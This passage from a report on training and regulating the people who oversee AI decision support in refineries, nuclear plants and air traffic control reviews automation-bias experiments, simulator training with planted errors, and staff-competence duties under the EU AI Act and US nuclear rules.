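| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures, AI | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Amazu and colleagues conclude from the Bayesian network that prioritised alarms with paper procedures worked best in the hardest conditions, but their other model ranks the AI group first and the paper group third. They did not directly compare those two groups' failure rates. Of the comparisons they did make, only prioritising the alarms significantly reduced failures in the flood (p = 0.034), and with about 30 tests on that pair of groups, one or two would look significant by chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that AI advice helped in the simpler upsets, but it does not show which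 kind of support is best in a flood.

The study also provides little evidence about competence. Participants' training and familiarity with the work did not help predict who would fail, but their own ratings of how well they had understood the situation did. However, nearly all of them were students with similar backgrounds, so their training varied little. And participants who had just overheated a reactor would naturally rate their understanding as poor.

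The biggest gap in the evidence on human oversight is that the description of the main experiment mentions no deliberately wrong advice from the AI. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 47 of the project's participants and treated the AI's suggestions as optimal. It measured the performance of participants who had the AI partly by how far they departed from its suggestions. Larger departures went with worse outcomes, as one would expect when the advice is good. An operator who blindly obeyed every suggestion would have scored perfectly on that measure. The project tested whether people benefit from good advice, and Manzey's older and simpler experiment remains the better guide to whether they would catch bad advice.

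### When there is time to check

Document assistants such as NIVA pose a different problem, because their users are rarely in a hurry. Stein writes about regulators who use AI to review safety documents, which can take months. Having several layers of review and having to write down their reasons should help them catch the AI's mistakes. But Stein argues that over months, reviewers get used to the AI being right, stop reading the dense documents behind its summaries, and assume that a colleague has checked. Regulators have only begun to use AI this way, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

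The clearest figures come from a randomised study, cited by Stein, in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing the clinicians an explanation of the biased AI's output made no significant difference. Their task was closer to reviewing a safety document than to running a plant, but the result is still a reason for plants not to rely on explanations as a substitute for competent reviewers.

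A plant also cannot find out how its staff would behave just by asking them. Stein cites a flight-simulator study in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not. In other experiments, people who felt personally accountable for their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, but having to follow a procedure did not protect them in the same way.

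For conclusions that matter to safety, Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. He also suggests planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, which would replace invented probabilities with measured ones. This test would need many planted errors. If a crew caught five out of ten, its true catch rate could plausibly lie between 19% and 81%, so the test could not distinguish the weak crew in the example from the strong one. Errors are safe to plant in a document review, but a control room crew would have to face them in a simulator.

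### Who should oversee the AI

Gaube and colleagues work through the example of air traffic control, where AI predicts flight paths, warns of possible collisions and recommends how to avoid them. Their analysis is unusually specific about who needs to know what, although they based it on a completed planning template rather than a study of a working control centre.

Front-line air traffic controllers oversee the AI from moment to moment. They are experts in traffic patterns, aircraft performance, local airspace and weather, and have some added training in the AI's known limitations. Their supervisors watch several sectors at once and monitor how busy each controller is. Both controllers and supervisors can immediately override a recommendation or disable a faulty system.

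Other people look for problems that wouldn't show up in any single recommendation. Safety engineers, software developers and experienced controllers with technical training study the logs for repeated errors and retrain the model if necessary. Compliance officers and auditors check the evidence that the system meets the rules, and they can suspend the system.

In this scheme, people who already know the job judge the AI's output in real time, and knowledge of AI adds to their expertise. The equivalent groups in a refinery would be the console operators and shift supervisors, then the process engineers and the supplier's data scientists, then the safety and compliance staff. Only the operators and supervisor are there at night. If an operator suspects at 3 a.m. that a change in the feed has made the model less accurate, they can switch it off, but they may have to wait until morning to find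 out whether they are right.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect in two ways. Air traffic controllers stay in practice because they direct traffic all day, while an operator who only watches closed-loop control does not. But a plant can often shut a unit down safely, and aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Two of the risks that Gaube and colleagues list for air traffic control would apply equally to a refinery: the front-line controller may be overloaded, and the controller and supervisor may be confused about which of them is responsible.

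### Whether expertise protects people

The systematic reviews that Stein cites find that experts are generally less likely than novices to accept wrong advice, though they sometimes do. This suggests that making operators more competent can improve oversight.

Automation bias may also look worse in experiments than it is at work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. These experts differed from the online workers in motivation as well as knowledge, so we can't tell from this comparison how much their expertise reduced the bias.

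The same difficulty affects *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Cadets have passed a demanding selection process and live under military discipline, so something other than training may explain the gap. The experiment also covered only errors of commission. An expert who is good at judging a recommendation may be no better than a novice at noticing that one is missing.

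Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and experts seem especially prone to rejecting correct advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experts discounted even superior recommendations, and experienced radiologists who dismissed an AI's advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which five are wrong. A sceptical crew that rejects four of the wrong ones and one in ten of the correct ones avoids four mistakes but loses nine or ten good recommendations. That may be acceptable if the crew does nearly as well on its own. Otherwise, teaching operators to distrust the AI could make the plant less safe.

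Expertise can also be tied to one plant. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (Andersen et al., 2018) reports that some nuclear operators in a simulator made mistakes because they applied knowledge of their home plant to a simulated plant that worked differently. An experienced operator who moves to another site may therefore need retraining before being able to judge the AI there. The operators in the study also showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If an AI gives a diagnosis before the operator has formed a view, the operator could come to favour evidence for that diagnosis.

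The evidence suggests that competence is a partial defence against errors, and that it works best when people know the particular plant and have a reason to check. It does not justify assuming that an experienced crew will catch nearly all of them.

### Overseeing a faster or better system

Some critics regard human oversight of advanced AI as nominal. In their view, no amount of training can enable an operator to really supervise a system that acts faster than people can follow or makes better decisions than they do.

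If harm follows within seconds and the crew needs five minutes to notice and diagnose the problem, they cannot act in time to prevent it. Training might cut the five minutes to three, which would still be too slow. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting AI agents, which may need guardrails built in before deployment.

But the speed of the AI matters less than the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm. The Yokkaichi column is slow enough for people to control by hand, so a crew there doesn't have to judge each move the AI makes. They can watch the level and take over if it is heading out of range.

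Human oversight is harder to justify when the AI makes better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge made a version of this argument in 1983. Suppose an AI chooses correctly between two options 98% of the time and the operator 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the AI is right about 84% of the time. An operator who overrode it at every disagreement would reverse more than five correct decisions for each mistake corrected.

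The operator can still contribute information the AI lacks. For example, a field operator may report that the gauge on a tank contradicts the sensor that feeds the model, or a maintenance crew may have isolated a pump an hour ago. In such cases the operator should override the AI, even if its judgement is usually better. An overseer needs to recognise the situations in which the AI fails, but does not have to outperform it in general. Plants can teach this skill, although it becomes harder to use as those situations become rarer and less obvious.

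The critics are right about cases where the operator has neither the time nor any independent information. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm they cannot prevent. Stein gives a military example from Iraq in 2003, when crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. The crews were formally in charge and well trained in other respects. But the analysis Stein cites attributed the shootdowns partly to training that had put too little emphasis on checking the system's classifications independently, so better training might have helped even there. Patriot crews also have far less time than most console operators.

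A legal duty to appoint an overseer, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, does not give operators more time to respond to an AI error. A plant can check whether they have enough time by running its most dangerous AI errors on a simulator and comparing how long the process takes to become unsafe with how long its crews take to respond. If a crew needs 10 minutes and the process becomes unsafe in 12, roughly the warning time that Honeywell reported at Port Arthur, practice could widen the margin to a comfortable one. If the process becomes unsafe in 30 seconds, the plant needs an interlock, and its safety assessment should not count the operator as a safeguard.

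## Training for work with AI and whether it works

Practice helps a crew only if it covers the situations they will have to handle. With AI, these include recommendations that are confident but wrong, which an operator may not see in years of ordinary work. A plant therefore has to plan what to teach, and the nuclear industry has a formal method for this.

### The systematic approach to training

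The method is called the systematic approach to training. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a different body from the IEA, promotes it worldwide, and regulators in many countries require or strongly recommend it. The IAEA's *Systematic Approach to Training for Nuclear Facility Personnel* (2021) divides it into five phases: analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation. According to an older IAEA guidebook, the industry had come to regard programmes based solely on experience as inappropriate. With a new AI system, there is also hardly any experience to draw on.

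Suppose a refinery is about to give its console operators AI recommendations during disturbances, such as which unit's steam to cut when the pressure drops.

In the analysis phase, the training staff and experienced operators list the tasks the AI adds to the job and rate each for difficulty, importance and frequency. Rejecting a bad recommendation is difficult, important and rare, so operators will not learn it on shift and will need to keep practising it. The staff then work out what knowledge, skills and attitudes each task requires. Some of this information has to come from the supplier. The IAEA advises companies building new nuclear facilities to require such data in the contract, and a refinery buying AI could do the same. Otherwise its instructors may not know enough about how the system fails to teach operators about it.

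According to the IAEA, analysis also often shows that training is the wrong solution. If operators miss recommendations because they appear on a screen behind the desk, the refinery should move the screen.

In the design phase, the staff write objectives and the questions that test them. A usable objective might be "During a steam shortage, decide within three minutes whether to accept the recommended cut, after checking at least one reading that the AI does not use." An instructor can tell whether a trainee has met this objective, but could not do so if the objective were to "understand AI".

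Development means preparing the material. The instructors turn records of past steam dips into exercises and write some wrong recommendations. A process engineer must confirm that a good operator could tell from the available information that each of these recommendations is wrong. Implementation is the teaching, which begins before operators use the system and continues for as long as they hold the job.

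In the evaluation phase, the plant finds out whether the training changed what people do at work. If operators pass the tests but still accept bad recommendations on shift, the exercises may have been too easy, or the shift may be too busy for anyone to check. After a major update to the AI, the staff should return to the analysis phase, because the new version may fail in different ways.

The full process takes a lot of work, so the IAEA recommends it only for staff whose jobs directly affect nuclear safety, such as control room operators and the technicians who maintain reactor controls. Many engineers get a reduced version, and finance staff get very little. A refinery could divide its staff in a similar way, with console operators in the group that gets the full process.

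The IAEA says the approach has proved effective over decades. But the agency's guide compiles the industry's experience, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of similar plants with and without the approach. The approach requires a plant to work out what the job requires, but it can't show which exercises will teach an operator to reject bad advice.

### What the operator has to learn

For the steam example, the content might look like this. The details are invented.

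| What the operator learns | In the steam example | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system measures | It reads the pressure sensor but knows nothing of what field operators report by radio | Freeze the sensor and see who asks for a reading from the local gauge |
| Where its data are thin | It has records of many dips in normal running but only one during a start-up | Show a confident recommendation during a start-up |
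| How it fails | It can miss a dip, name the wrong cause or recommend the wrong cut | Practise each failure separately |
| When to override it | An independent reading contradicts it, or the unit is in a condition it has hardly seen | Mix good and bad recommendations |
| How to run the plant without it | The operator ranks the units and cuts steam by hand | Switch the AI off in the middle of a disturbance |

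Operators cannot easily tell from the console when a recommendation is based on little data. A refinery unit may run for years between shutdowns, so five years of records can contain thousands of hours of steady running and only one start-up. A recommendation based on that start-up may look exactly like one based on hundreds of ordinary dips during steady running. Operators therefore need a list of the conditions in which the AI has so little data that its recommendations are close to guesses.

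When an operator should override the AI depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If following a bad recommendation would do 20 times as much damage as rejecting a good one, the operator should reject any recommendation with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being wrong. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. Operators won't do this calculation during a steam shortage, but engineers can do it beforehand and turn the result into a simple rule, such as "if the local gauge disagrees, don't follow the recommendation".

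Staff who use a chatbot also have to learn how to ask it questions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items for survival scenarios and then got advice from an AI assistant. People with better initial rankings got better advice. When the assistant repeated more of a person's mistakes, its advice was worse, and so was that person's final ranking. Similarly, if a mechanic asks "is it the bearing again?", the assistant could repeat a wrong guess. Describing the symptoms without suggesting a cause seems safer, although the experiment did not test this on repairs.

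### Ways to practise

A full-scope simulator is a working copy of the control room. Trainees sit at the same panels and screens they use on shift, but a computer model of the plant supplies the readings and responds to the controls. An instructor starts a disturbance, adds faults such as a stuck valve, and plays the field operator on the radio. Afterwards, the instructor can replay the session and ask the trainees what they thought was happening at each point. Trainees can make mistakes that would wreck a real unit, and in an afternoon they can practise several emergencies they might otherwise never see.

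To train people to work with AI, the plant has to add the AI to its simulator, where it may behave differently than it does in service. A model trained on years of noisy sensor data may respond to the simulator's smooth readings with alerts it would never give in service, or fail to give alerts it normally would. Engineers can check for this by comparing the model's output on the simulator with its output on recordings of real events. For some exercises, it is simpler to disconnect the AI and have the instructor write its recommendations.

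This also allows practice with wrong advice. The instructor might have the system miss a fault, misdiagnose it, or diagnose it correctly but recommend the wrong action. Bad advice has to be much more common in training than in service. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, a session of ten recommendations at that error rate would have only a 1% chance of including a mistake. Instructors should then tell trainees how often the system is wrong in service, or trainees may reject good advice on shift.

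*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests similar exercises for clinicians, using simulations with intentionally wrong AI recommendations. Like Stein, it recommends forming an independent view before consulting the AI. It also recommends that clinicians stop to reconsider when the AI's output conflicts with what they see at the bedside. An operator with ten minutes could do a short version of this by saying what seems wrong before opening the recommendation, but an operator with two minutes may not have time.

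Scheduled manual operation keeps up the skills that the crew would need without the AI. On a calm day, the supervisor switches the AI off and an operator runs the column by hand for part of a shift. This uses more steam and carries some risk of an upset, so the plant has to choose the day carefully and agree when to stop. Manual shifts can maintain an operator's feel for the process, but practice in calm conditions is easier than the real takeovers that Bainbridge had in mind, so operators still need a simulator to train for difficult takeovers.

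The design of the AI affects how much manual practice operators get in ordinary work. In a 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had to carry out the aid's recommended actions themselves got better at stabilising the system by hand over the session, while those whose aid carried out the actions did not show the same improvement. All the students could still diagnose faults. A plant where operators carry out the AI's recommendations themselves may therefore need fewer scheduled manual shifts, though the experiment lasted only hours and operators must retain these skills for years.

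In supervised work on shift, a trainee uses the system on the real plant beside a qualified operator, who asks for the reasons behind each decision and signs off the tasks the trainee can do alone. This is a good way to learn how the system normally behaves, because the readings and the time pressure are real. It is a poor way to learn how the system fails, because the trainee sees only the problems that happen to occur on shift. If five crews shared the five steam events forecast at Port Arthur, each crew would see one, and none would see a false warning because all five warnings were correct.

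Companies are also adding AI to the simulators themselves. In October 2026 Nuclearn, a nuclear AI company, and GSE Solutions, which makes nuclear plant simulators, announced they would combine their products. According to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*, instructors will be able to describe a scenario in ordinary language and have the AI write it. The AI will also summarise how trainees performed, set quizzes that adapt to them and explain the plant's physics.

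This could save instructors a lot of preparation and make exercises less predictable. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who had practised instrument failures in airline training did no better than the others, and predictable exercises may be one reason. The announcement gives no results, however, and an instructor who relies on an AI summary can miss a trainee's mistake, just as an operator can miss a fault. Halldale also reports that Nuclearn plans to use simulator data to build decision support for operators. If the same company's AI advises operators and writes their exercises, the advice and the exercises may leave out the same kinds of failure. A human instructor who knows the plant should still write some of the scenarios.

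### Training with an aid that fails

The best evidence on training people with deliberately wrong advice comes from a series of experiments in Berlin. In the main experiment, published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some saw the aid fail during training, while the others only heard that it might.

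The people who had experienced failures checked the aid's diagnoses significantly more thoroughly afterwards, but still did not always check everything. About one in five of all the participants followed a false diagnosis in the test. That is only about five people, too few to show whether the training prevented this mistake.

The training also did not make people more watchful in general. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, cite a 2006 report on the same kind of training. Trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not check the plant any more often while the diagnostic aid was reporting no fault.

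Bahner and colleagues then tried the opposite training on 23 engineering students. All of them learned to find faults by hand and were warned that the aid could fail. For about half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told these students how well they had detected faults. In the test, the aid worked nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% also overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training.

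When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned group had learned almost as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. At a refinery, the first real failure could cause an accident, so it is better for operators to first experience a failure in training.

The practice did not help with false diagnoses. The aid gave one at the end of the test, and 74% of the participants followed it, in almost equal numbers from each group. This comparison is weak on its own, because by then both groups had seen the aid miss faults. But during the first nine faults, when only the trained group had seen it fail, both groups looked at about 60% of the readings relevant to checking its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function of an aid, because people learn to distrust only the function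 that failed.

The strongest result for this kind of training comes from the second experiment in Manzey and colleagues' 2012 work. Half of the 88 engineering students received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. All 88 received one later, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. Two of the 44 students who had already seen a false diagnosis followed the later one, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

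Nearly all of this difference came from the shorter sessions. After five correct diagnoses, none of the 22 students with earlier experience followed the false one, compared with six of the 22 without it. After 20 correct diagnoses, two students with earlier experience and three without it followed the false one. The protection may fade as the aid keeps being right, or the change may be due to chance, since the numbers are tiny. Although their stated trust in the aid had largely recovered, the students with earlier experience kept checking throughout the longer session, which is evidence against fading. They looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. However, the longest sessions lasted two hours, and in a plant the effect would need to last for months.

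Five of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Instructors could make trainees say what a reading is and what it should be before they accept a diagnosis. The experiment did not test that, but it would be very easy to try.

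These results seem to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which says that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The review predates the 2012 experiment, and training can make an error less common without preventing it entirely. Two trained students still followed the false diagnosis. Practice with the right kind of failure probably reduces automation bias, but a plant should expect some of it to remain.

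It is less certain how far this applies to real operators. The students had just learned the simulation and had nothing at stake. An experienced operator knows the plant far better and has stronger reasons to check, but has also seen the AI be right hundreds of times.

Misplaced confidence in AI can lead even experienced professionals into error. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The advice was correct for the first ten, to make the system credible, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

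A plant that demonstrates its AI only on cases it gets right is introducing it to operators in the same way as the study's first ten mammograms, on which the AI was correct. The study had no group without those ten, so how much they affected the results is unknown. Console operators can also check the AI's advice against other instruments or phone someone, which a radiologist looking at one image often can't do.

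### Warnings and general courses

Warning people that an AI can make mistakes takes less time than having them practice with its failures, but a warning may not be enough. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, about 200 people classified samples with the help of a biased AI. Of those told that it could make mistakes, 93% later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of the rest. But participants were asked this at the end, and people who have heard that there may be errors are more likely to say they saw some. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

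Everyone in the missed-fault experiment received a warning, but most of those who received only a warning still missed the first fault. Warnings are easy to give and worth giving, but plant managers shouldn't treat them as a substitute for practice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, finds mixed results for other attempts to improve their reliance on it, including some that make users think before they see or accept the advice. Explanations help people understand the advice, but studies have often found that they also increase over-reliance. The review adds that researchers often ignore task difficulty, which can change how people use AI. It is therefore risky to apply a result from an easy classification task to an alarm flood.

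Medical trials now include doctors who have had AI training, but they can't show what the training achieved unless they also include doctors who haven't had it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares trained doctors who receive wrong advice with trained doctors who receive correct advice, so it can measure how vulnerable doctors remain after training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* covers a trial in which some of 72 trained doctors see an on-screen prompt, which can test whether the prompt helps them.

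### Why trained workers report better results

The broadest evidence for AI training comes from the OECD's survey of 5,334 workers in manufacturing and finance. The OECD says that investment in training "pays off" because trained AI users more often report that AI has improved their performance and working conditions. Capgemini, quoting the research before publication, says that 90% of trained users reported better performance, compared with 70% of untrained users. In the underlying paper, Lane and colleagues say only that training is "associated with" better outcomes.

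The workers were not assigned to training at random, so the trained and untrained groups may have differed from the start. A company that pays for training may also buy better software, and it may have chosen its most motivated staff for it. Lane and colleagues found that consulting workers was also associated with better outcomes, and companies that train their staff may be more likely to consult them.

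Differences in software alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose training has no effect, and 95% of workers with good software say it improves their performance, compared with 65% of those with poor software. If five in six trained workers have good software but only one in six untrained workers do, 90% of the trained group and 70% of the untrained group will report an improvement. The real imbalance is unlikely to be this large, and some of the benefit may well come from training, but the survey can't show how much.

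The survey also recorded workers' opinions of their own performance. These may be a reasonable measure for a bank clerk who wants to finish reports faster, but they could be misleading for a control room operator. An operator who accepts every recommendation will work quickly, feel well supported and perhaps report a great improvement, but will also accept the recommendations that are wrong.

### Attendance and competence

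More than half of the AI users in the OECD survey had received training paid for by their employer. This figure measures attendance, which is necessary for learning but doesn't show that people learned anything. Two operators can attend the same 40-hour course, but only one may learn to catch most of the AI's mistakes, so competence has to be demonstrated separately.

Reports from plants can blur the same distinction. At Yokkaichi, operators spent six months reviewing the AI's proposed valve settings, with the authority to reject them. This gave them long practice on the real process, which most classroom courses don't offer. But the six months describes only the length of the exercise, and the column's steam savings and years of steady running mainly reflect the AI's performance. The number of bad settings the operators rejected, the number of good ones they rejected by mistake, and how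 well each operator can hold the level by hand today would help show how skilled the crew is.

The operators at Port Arthur who acted on steam forecasts evidently believed them and had time to use them. This does not show how they would respond to a false forecast, but the refinery could test that on a simulator without waiting for one to occur during operations.

A hospital simulation shows what such a test could measure. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* examined whether clinicians in a realistic physical simulation spotted unsafe treatment recommendations from an AI. It also tracked their eye movements. Eye-tracking could show an instructor whether an operator ever looked at the right gauge, but the operator's decision is better evidence because, as the Berlin students showed, people can look at a reading without taking it in.

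The test has to include good recommendations as well as bad ones, because an operator who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It also has to be long enough to tell strong operators from weak ones. Suppose a plant gives each operator five bad recommendations and passes anyone who catches at least four. An operator who normally catches half would pass 19% of the time, and one who normally catches 80% would fail 26% of the time. With 20 bad recommendations and a pass mark of 14, those figures fall to 6% and 9%, but the test takes four times as long.

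Judging the programme takes less testing per person than judging an individual. If 40 operators each face five bad recommendations, the plant has 200 results, enough to estimate the average catch rate to within about seven percentage points. This assumes the results are independent, which is slightly optimistic. The plant could therefore learn whether its training is effective well before it could be sure about any one operator.

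A test of the training would still need a comparison group, since operators may improve just from using the AI for a few months. Few plants can spare all their crews at once, so most will have to train them in turn anyway. If a plant chooses the order at random and tests every crew once half have finished training, the crews still waiting serve as the untrained group that the OECD survey could not provide. A plant with five crews has too few for a firm answer, but several plants with the same AI system could pool their results.

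## What laws and regulators require of staff

Few plants have to test whether their crews can catch an AI system's mistakes. Laws have long required competent staff in some safety-critical jobs, but most of these laws predate modern AI and treat it like any other change to the plant. The European Union's AI Act goes further and will make competent oversight a condition of using certain AI systems. In July 2026, however, lawmakers softened one of its staff requirements and postponed others. Most AI in a refinery also falls outside the Act's strictest rules.

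### The duty to support AI literacy

The AI Act separates the provider, the company that develops an AI system, from the deployer, the company that uses it. (An "operator" in the Act is also a company, not a person at a console.)

Article 4 of the AI Act covers AI at work in general, including chatbots. From February 2025 it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff working with AI had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that wording. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

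According to the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duty was softened because companies had complained that a strict duty did not suit all of them, and because it was a particular burden on small firms. The objection is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot, but the softer wording applies equally to a chemical works.

Companies must still consider their employees' knowledge and experience and how those employees will use the AI. A refinery would therefore struggle to justify giving its console operators the same general course as its accountants. But it could comply with Article 4 without showing that any operator had learned to recognise a bad recommendation from the AI.

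### Competent people to oversee high-risk AI

The stricter duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design and supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when they behave abnormally and interpret their output. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and bring the system to a safe stop.

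Unusually for a law, Article 14 also addresses automation bias, requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system. The Berlin experiment on missed faults suggests that awareness alone is a weak defence. A paragraph in the manual may not be enough, because Article 9 also obliges providers to consider what training users are likely to have, and to train them where appropriate.

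Article 13 may help a plant's instructors more, because it requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state how accurate the system is, which known conditions could make it dangerous or less accurate, and what oversight it needs. At present a plant has to negotiate for this information in the contract.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". On a plain reading, a company with nobody suitable on the night shift cannot legally run the system at night. Even a well-trained operator would not meet the requirement if they had to phone a manager before switching the AI off, because they would lack the authority. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

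The Act does not define "necessary competence", prescribe an exam or say how often a company should retest its staff. A cautious company might require each overseer to reject planted errors on a simulator, while another might accept a certificate from a half-day course. The Digital Omnibus now requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which could narrow the range of standards companies use. Until then, companies must choose their own standard and risk an authority later finding it too low.

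### Which industrial systems count as high-risk

An industrial AI system can be high-risk in two ways: as a safety component in the running of certain infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, or as a safety component of a product that an outside body must assess before sale. The law firm Alston & Bird lists pressure equipment among the products covered. Oil refining and chemical production are not on the infrastructure list, so AI used there is high-risk only if it qualifies through a product, such as a boiler.

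The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only assists users, automates work or improves performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A system like the one at Yokkaichi, which moves two valves to save steam, would therefore count only if a failure could hurt someone despite the alarms and interlocks. An engineer has to assess this for each installation.

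| AI system | Duties concerning staff and oversight | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in general | Support AI literacy (Article 4) | 27 July 2026, in its softer form |
| Safety component in electricity, gas, heating or water supply | Design for oversight (Article 14) and competent overseers (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a product such as pressure equipment | Articles 14 and 26 | 2 August 2028 |
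| Safety component of machinery | New machinery rules that reflect Article 14 but need not include Article 26 | By 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main system of rules. The Commission must add design requirements for high-risk AI to the separate law on machinery, but it does not have to add the duty to assign competent overseers. An EU directive still requires employers to train workers to use their work equipment.

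Many systems will also be exempt from the new requirements because they are already on sale. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of an infrastructure system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A grid company could therefore install such a model in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26. This spares companies from reassessing equipment that already works, but gives providers a reason to delay design improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

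### Grid tools on either side of the line

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of what should count as high-risk. The draft appeared in May, before the narrower definition became law, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance-software company Secure Privacy (2026).

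Under the draft, infrastructure AI is high-risk only if its user is a "critical entity", a company that a national government has designated as essential. The same system would therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out, although operators at both would need the same training.

An AI pressure sensor in a water network would be high-risk. A model that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline would not, provided that the pipeline's existing safety systems work independently of it. The examples for electricity are harder to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because it then merely "exists to enrich the decision-making process".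 A grid company could describe many tools either way.

The European Commission also excludes a tool that predicts outages and warns the control centre, which can then switch loads to prevent them. The Commission reasons that the tool does not act by itself, is only one precaution among several, and causes no outage if it gives a false warning. This reasoning leaves out the outages that the tool misses, for which automation bias could leave operators unprepared. A false warning could also lead an operator to switch loads unnecessarily.

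The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to reserve the strictest rules for AI that directly protects people. It makes less sense as a way to ensure competence, because decision support depends heavily on the operator's judgement. If the final guidelines keep these examples, a control room could rely on several AI advisory tools every night with no legal duty beyond supporting AI literacy.

### Personal licences at US nuclear plants

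American nuclear plants, by contrast, must follow strict rules on competence that do not mention AI. The two main ones are 10 CFR 50.120, which covers training programmes, and 10 CFR Part 55, which covers licences for reactor operators. The details here are as of 2025, when President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to overhaul its regulations by November 2026.

Section 50.120 requires a plant to base its training on a systematic analysis of each job. The rule covers nine groups of staff, including shift supervisors, field operators, mechanics, electricians, instrument technicians and supporting engineers. The plant has to test trainees during the course, check how they perform at work afterwards, and revise the training when the plant or its procedures change. If a fault-prediction model changes how mechanics decide which pump to open, the rule gives the plant a reason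 to revise their training.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Congress told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set training requirements, but the agency relied on a policy statement and the industry's own voluntary programmes. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had wanted binding requirements, and the NRC issued its training rule in 1993. Europe has just moved away from binding requirements on AI literacy, although Article 4 of the EU AI Act applies to every kind of business and the American rule only to nuclear plants.

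Part 55 requires anyone who operates the reactor controls, or directs others who do, to hold a personal licence from the NRC. Candidates take a written exam and an operating test that includes work on a simulator. The licence lasts six years. Holders must also complete a requalification programme of retraining and testing, which repeats in cycles of up to two years. They take an operating test every year and a written exam in each cycle.

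To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months in a licensed position. This prevents someone who has spent a year in an office from returning to the controls without preparation. But the rule sets no minimum for manual adjustments, so if AI took over more of the control work, operators could meet it with much less practice. Requalification would then have to supply the missing practice, and whether it did would depend on how often crews faced a simulated AI failure.

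### The rules for a refinery

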